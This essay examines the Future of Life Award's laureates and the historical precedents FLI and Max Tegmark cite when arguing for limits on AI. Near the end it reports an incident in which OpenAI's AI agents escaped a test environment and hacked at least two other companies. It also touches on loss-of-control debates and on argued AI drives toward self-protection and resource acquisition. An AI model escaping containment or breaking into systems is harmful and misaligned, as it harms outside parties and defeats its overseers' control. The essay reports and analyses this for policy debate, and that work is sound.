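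FLI's figure of about 200 million lives saved is harder to accept. FLI attributes it to UNICEF, while Axios attributes it to FLI. Spread over the 41 years between the declaration of eradication in 1979 and the award, it is nearly 5 million lives a year. That is about the average annual death toll from smallpox in the twentieth century up to eradication, if the disease killed 300 to 500 million people in that time. FLI used the higher figure in its press release and the lower one in a podcast with Foege and Zhdanov's family (Future of Life Institute, 2020).

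The average is a poor guide to what would have happened after 1979, because vaccination had already driven smallpox out of Europe and North America. The WHO's usual estimate for 1967 is about 2 million deaths. If deaths had continued at that rate, eradication would have saved about 82 million lives by 2020. Population growth would raise that total and continued vaccination would lower it. So eradication saved tens of millions of lives, and 200 million is possible only if ordinary vaccination programmes would have made little further progress.

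### Farman, Solomon, Andersen and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a further reaction, and can then do the same to another ozone molecule. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground.

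In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far larger than anyone had predicted. Susan Solomon led an expedition there in 1986 and helped explain the hole. Reactions on the surfaces of very cold clouds turn chlorine into a more active form, which destroys ozone once sunlight returns in spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, on 16 September 1987. Stephen Andersen, of the US Environmental Protection Agency, then founded and for many years co-chaired the panel that helped 240 industrial sectors find replacements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2021* (2021).

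FLI says that Farman's discovery "galvanized" governments and that the Montreal Protocol averted a catastrophe which could have ended agriculture worldwide. Its announcement cites no study for the claim about agriculture. The claim about the discovery is partly right. Governments signed a framework treaty on ozone in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper appeared, so they were already working on the problem. Conclusive aircraft measurements linking the hole to chlorine came out about two weeks after the protocol was signed. The hole probably mattered more afterwards, when governments turned the protocol's original 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out.

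Somebody else would have found the ozone hole before long, since a NASA satellite had recorded the same low ozone values. Farman's team brought the discovery forward, perhaps by only a year or so.

Industry made the treaty much easier to agree. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, backed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. A company with a replacement to sell has less reason to fight a ban, and its customers can give up the old product without giving up refrigeration. This is why Andersen may have the best individual claim of the three. His panel brought engineers and companies together to find out which replacements worked, so governments could then tighten the rules with some confidence. The political scientist Ted Parson, who has written a history of the ozone treaties, said in FLI's announcement that Andersen "made the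 Montreal Protocol happen". That is generous, because governments had signed the protocol before the panel existed, but it reasonably describes what came next.

### The nuclear winter scientists

In 2022 FLI honoured eight people for discovering nuclear winter and making it widely known. Jeannie Peterson, an editor of the journal *Ambio*, commissioned research on the environmental effects of nuclear war, and in 1982 she published a paper by Paul Crutzen and John Birks on the effect of smoke. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues then calculated how far temperatures would fall, and Soviet researchers including Georgiy Stenchikov got similar results from their own model. Alan Robock later became one of the main researchers on the subject.

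Burning cities would produce huge amounts of soot. Firestorms could lift some of it into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. It would spread around the world and block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

Scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, because that depends on how much of each city burns and how much soot reaches the stratosphere. The first American calculations left out the oceans, which store heat and soften the cooling. In 1986 Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used a fuller model and found milder cooling, closer to a "nuclear autumn". Later models produced more severe forecasts. KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022) reproduces the text of an FLI film, according to which the winter could last a decade and even a regional war might starve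 billions. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot would reach the stratosphere. Robock and his colleagues rejected the team's assumptions about the fires.

The political claim is even more doubtful. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022) states that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both credited the discovery with helping to end the arms race. Gorbachev did say in a 2000 interview that the Soviet and American models had been a great stimulus to him. Reagan mentioned scientists' warnings in 1985 and compared them with the "year without a summer" that followed a volcanic eruption. Historians who think the theory mattered can cite these remarks.

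There is little sign that the theory of nuclear winter changed Reagan's mind. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence. The film's text suggests that acceptance of the theory helped to persuade Reagan that a nuclear war can never be won and must never be fought, but he had said so in a radio address in April 1982, before Crutzen and Birks published their paper. The theory may well have influenced Gorbachev, though he also had economic reasons to want fewer weapons.

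Some of these laureates also fit the award's wording badly. The award is for people who have not received much recognition, but Sagan was already one of the most famous scientists in the world when he took up nuclear winter.

### The series as a whole

The 2023 award went to five people behind the films *The Day After* and *WarGames*. Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed", but this falls well short of proving that the film reduced the risk of war. FLI gave the 2024 award, its latest, to pioneers of computer ethics and AI safety.

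The first two laureates were military officers, and the 2023 winners were film-makers and a television executive. The awards are therefore better evidence that individuals can matter than that scientists in particular can. The best-documented successes also came from people who worked inside large programmes for years, which is rather different from a single refusal aboard a submarine.

| Year | Honouree | Type of action | Strength of the causal evidence |
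|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Arkhipov | Refusal, in FLI's account | Weak to moderate: late and conflicting testimony |
| 2018 | Petrov | Judgement under alarm | Weak: a launch needed several further steps |
| 2019 | Meselson | Persuasion | Moderate on toxins, weaker on the 1969 decision and the treaty |
| 2020 | Zhdanov | Persuasion | Fairly strong: an earlier proposal had failed |
| 2020 | Foege | Programme-building | Strong, though the figure of 200 million lives is doubtful |
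| 2021 | Farman and Solomon | Discovery | Moderate: talks had begun, and others were close to finding the hole |
| 2021 | Andersen | Programme-building | Fairly strong on the phase-out of CFCs |
| 2022 | Eight nuclear winter laureates | Discovery and persuasion | Moderate on Gorbachev, weak on Reagan |
| 2023 | Makers of two films | Persuasion | Weak: a recorded reaction but no clear change of policy |

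## How does the institute apply these cases to AI, and does the argument hold?

When FLI announced Meselson's award in 2019, Tegmark credited him with helping to draw "a clear red line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of biology". A red line here is a publicly stated limit on what people may do with a technology. Gronlund reported that Tegmark called the line in biology an inspiration for people who want to draw a similar one for AI and ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack.

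The Future of Life Institute had used the comparison before. In 2015 it published an open letter against autonomous weapons, in which AI researchers wrote that chemists and biologists had supported agreements that "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons. This overstated the success of the biological treaty, which the Soviet Union violated for about twenty years. The letter, reprinted in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, also contains an argument much like the one Meselson made after visiting Fort Detrick. Autonomous weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so the signers expected them to become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators.

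### What Meselson thought of the comparison

Six weeks before the ceremony, Tegmark asked Meselson about the comparison on the Future of Life Institute podcast, and Meselson was much less sure of it than Tegmark.

Tegmark asked Meselson how much resistance he had met and what today's campaigners could learn from it. Meselson said there had been little, because biological weapons "didn't have a lot of boosters". He judged a weapon's importance by the rank of the officers behind it. The chemical and biological office hardly ever produced a general, while the artillery and infantry produced many. He said treaties on "war between robots" might be much harder to get, but that he had not thought about it and did not know enough to have an opinion.

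Tegmark then said that supporters of autonomous weapons often tell him how cheap these weapons will be, while Meselson had treated cheapness as a reason to ban a weapon. Meselson agreed that even one such weapon could do great harm in a terrorist's hands. But he saw a continuous path from existing arms to autonomous ones, running from the fist to the stone, the arrow, the bullet and the drone. Disease and poison are not on that path, so a treaty can separate them from other weapons. He knew the US military was very interested in autonomous weapons, and said, "I'm not so sure that you could stop it".

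His doubt about where to draw the line seems right, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval may need only a software change to attack without it. The argument from cheapness is also weaker for drones than it was for biological weapons in 1969. The United States could give up a cheap weapon of mass destruction because it already had an expensive one, but an army that is short of soldiers may have no substitute for autonomous drones.

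Critics also say that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. Tegmark asked whether people could have said the same about the BWC. Meselson replied that most sceptics misunderstand verification, which doesn't have to find every hidden weapon as long as there is a decent chance of finding one and a heavy penalty when that happens. If a government runs 20 secret sites and each has an independent 5 percent chance of discovery in a given year, the chance that at least one is found that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

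This method only works if investigators can recognise what they find. An anthrax fermentor with no civilian purpose is strong evidence, but an autonomous drone can look exactly like a human-operated one. The method suits large AI training runs better, since they need big data centres that are hard to hide.

Tegmark thought stigma could partly make up for weak verification. He said that if he tried to start a secret bioweapons project at MIT, he would struggle to persuade any biology student to join. Meselson said this made perfect sense. The argument is less convincing outside an open university. Stigma did not stop the Soviet Union from staffing Biopreparat, and it can fail wherever a state hides the purpose of the work or makes the work hard to refuse.

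The reward Tegmark had in mind was a good reputation. He said MIT students associate biology with cures, while physicists still feel guilty about nuclear weapons. Meselson did not discuss the comparison with AI at this point and talked about the risks of changing the human genome. Biology probably owes its reputation at least as much to vaccines and antibiotics as to the treaty. FLI also does not now treat the danger from biology as settled. It was a partner in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which is about how AI might increase that danger.

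Meselson was firmer about the fear that a ban would hold back research. He said war takes scientists away from basic science, and gave the example of Francis Crick, who worked on naval weapons before he worked on DNA. He also suggested his own modern parallel, cyber warfare, which he thought might erase the distinction between war and peace, as biological weapons could have done.

### The precedents FLI has used since

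Since 2023 FLI's best-known campaigns have been about advanced AI in general, and Tegmark has mostly used other precedents for them.

The first was the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers wrote that society "has hit pause on other technologies" with potentially catastrophic effects and could do so again. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments*, they wanted developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months, but not to stop all AI research. The leading companies went on to train larger models.

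FLI then brought AI into the award itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) names three winners:

- **James Moor**, a Dartmouth philosopher who had died by then, argued that computers are "logically malleable". People can make them do almost anything that they can describe in logical steps, so new uses keep appearing before there are rules for them.
- **Batya Friedman** founded value-sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account while designing a technology.
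- **Steve Omohundro** argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to develop some of the same drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources.

FLI mentioned the film-makers, the nuclear winter scientists and the ozone laureates in the press release, but Meselson appears only in the page's list of past awards. The 2024 prize cannot support FLI's case as the earlier ones might, because although its three winners may have prepared people well for the dangers of AI, nobody can yet say that they helped to avert a catastrophe.

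In October 2025 FLI organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They wanted the prohibition to last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely. The statement is one sentence long and cites no precedent.

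Tegmark himself offered an example a few days later in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He cited human cloning, which he said people had stigmatised and then banned, to answer the objection that companies will always build whatever is profitable. Cloning is not a very good example, because nobody had shown that it would be safe or profitable, and the United States had no federal law against it when he spoke.

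Tegmark used other comparisons in a debate hosted by Shapira (*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). His opponent, Dean Ball, is a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark compared AI with medicines, which companies must test before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve them, and with hydrogen bombs and research that makes viruses more dangerous. He wrongly said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had harmed over a hundred thousand American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, insisted on evidence and refused to approve it. The true story would have supported his argument better, since it shows an official preventing a disaster.

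FLI's campaigning in 2026 follows the same pattern. In February, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) called on lawmakers to turn such limits into law and warned that autonomous weapons would put cheap means of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists and hostile states. That warning is close to Meselson's 1963 argument, but the statement mentioned neither Meselson nor the ban. At an MIT event that year, Tegmark talked about nuclear reactors, seat belts and the FDA, according to Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*. In *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, an episode of FLI's podcast, a guest drew comparisons with tobacco.

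The change makes sense, because FLI is asking for something different. Meselson wanted governments to give up a weapon, while Tegmark now wants companies to prove that a product is safe before they sell it, as drug companies do. FLI still wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin that November.

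Other campaigners still cite the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), sometimes for the wrong reason. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists biological weapons treaties among the precedents for verifying compliance, although verification is the main thing the BWC lacks.

### The argument in steps

FLI's use of its laureates amounts to an argument like this:

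1. Biological weapons, nuclear war, smallpox and the loss of the ozone layer threatened or caused enormous harm.
2. People deliberately prevented or reduced that harm.
3. Individuals who acted in time, many of them scientists, made much of the difference.
4. AI is similar enough for the same kind of action to work.
5. Therefore people who act now can avert a catastrophe from AI.

The dangers were real, and people did reduce some of them. The evidence that they did is much stronger for smallpox and ozone than for biological weapons, because the weapons' defects also discouraged governments from building them.

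It is harder to know how often individuals make the difference, and a prize for successes is poor evidence of that. FLI's list of winners could look the same whether eight of ten warnings had worked or eight of a thousand.

Scientists' attempts to restrain nuclear weapons have sometimes failed. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless it had refused to surrender on publicly stated terms. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1949 a government committee of experts under Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. The committee got a good hearing, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead a few months later.

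FLI can reply that the cases only have to show that restraint is possible. This is a fair reply to the heads of AI companies who, Tegmark says, tell him in private that superintelligence is more or less inevitable. Nixon's decision proves that a great power can give up a whole class of weapons while its main rival still has them. But it is weak evidence of how likely restraint is, which a person also needs to know when deciding whether to spend a career on the problem or rely on others to solve it.

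Meselson is modest about how far others could repeat what he did. When Statecraft asked for advice to people working against the spread of other weapons, he said "Go to the top", but added that he was not sure he could have done so without knowing Kissinger. He said even a very distinguished person usually finds this hard. Asked what chemical and biological deterrence could teach people worried about AI, he answered only that he had never worked on deterrence. In his papers, he had argued against having the weapons in the first place.

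### Is AI similar enough?

The biggest difference is that many powerful people want AI, whereas the armed services barely defended biological weapons in 1969. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow the two military uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist similar pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

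Money also matters, as Meselson explained on the podcast when talking about climate change. He said scientists who want to limit fossil fuels are up against "the whole economy and big financial interests", and he expected them to convince people "but maybe not in time".

FLI's supporters can answer that the value of biological weapons was also in dispute in 1969. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and Meselson helped to persuade civilians that the weapons were a liability to the United States. People might come to think the same about superintelligence. Tegmark told Ball that countries compete in two races, one to build useful AI that they can control and another, which he calls a suicide race, to be first to release something that nobody can control. On this view, each country has good reason to stay out of the second race even if its rival does not.

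This is the best part of the comparison. In one respect it is stronger than Meselson's original argument, because an uncontrollable AI could endanger its owner immediately, while a cheap biological weapon endangered its inventor mainly after other countries had copied it.

The argument depends on governments believing that they would lose control of AI. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent without regulation like the FDA's, while Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Meselson did not face such a disagreement, because officers already knew that they could not predict what biological weapons would do.

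Tegmark believes that Chinese leaders are open to the argument. He told Ball that Elon Musk had warned senior officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would run China, and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. This is weak evidence, since China already had rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022.

AI is also harder to define than a weapon. Ball's main objection to the 2025 statement was that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems most people would want, such as one that could solve the outstanding problems in mathematics and speed up medical research. Moor's point about malleability helps explain the difficulty, since one system can do all these things and many others.

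Biologists have a similar problem, because a vaccine maker and a weapons maker may grow the same bacteria. The BWC deals with it by banning biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. That approach could work for some misuses of AI, but it would not work for superintelligence, because the companies trying to build it have peaceful purposes and FLI fears they will lose control of it anyway.

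Tegmark answered that a law need not define superintelligence. It could list outcomes society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems will not cause these outcomes. He said the 2025 statement was vague on purpose, to build political support first and leave the details to experts.

Ball replied that regulators ask aircraft makers for specific facts about parts, not for proof that a plane will never crash, and that the equivalent facts are hard to identify for a system that can do almost anything. He also feared that a licensing body would block useful systems to protect jobs. Tegmark's proposal avoids having to define superintelligence, but it requires a way to test for it instead. As Ball noticed, the proposal is also much weaker than a ban.

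### A test of insiders' influence

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,171 signatures within about a day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement does not mention biological weapons, although one signer compares AI with splitting the atom in a personal comment.

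The letter tests whether scientists today can do what Meselson did, under conditions that are better in some ways and worse in others. Meselson was an outsider, and his main opponents were the people who made the weapons. Today, many of the people who make AI are asking for restraint, and their employers can easily get meetings with officials in Washington.

The United States could give up biological weapons alone because it lost little by it, but the signers write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is presumably why the signers asked for tools to slow everybody down and did not promise to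 slow down themselves. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the tools are for use if a slowdown becomes necessary.

A scandal helped them, as the dead sheep at Dugway had helped Meselson. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI itself also said it hoped to contribute to work on pacing led by the US government.

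Politicians have since gone further than the signers asked. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons (Gizmodo, *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*). The bill had not become law by early December. The letter may have made such a bill easier to propose, but Sanders was already a critic of the AI companies, so it is hard to give the signers much credit.
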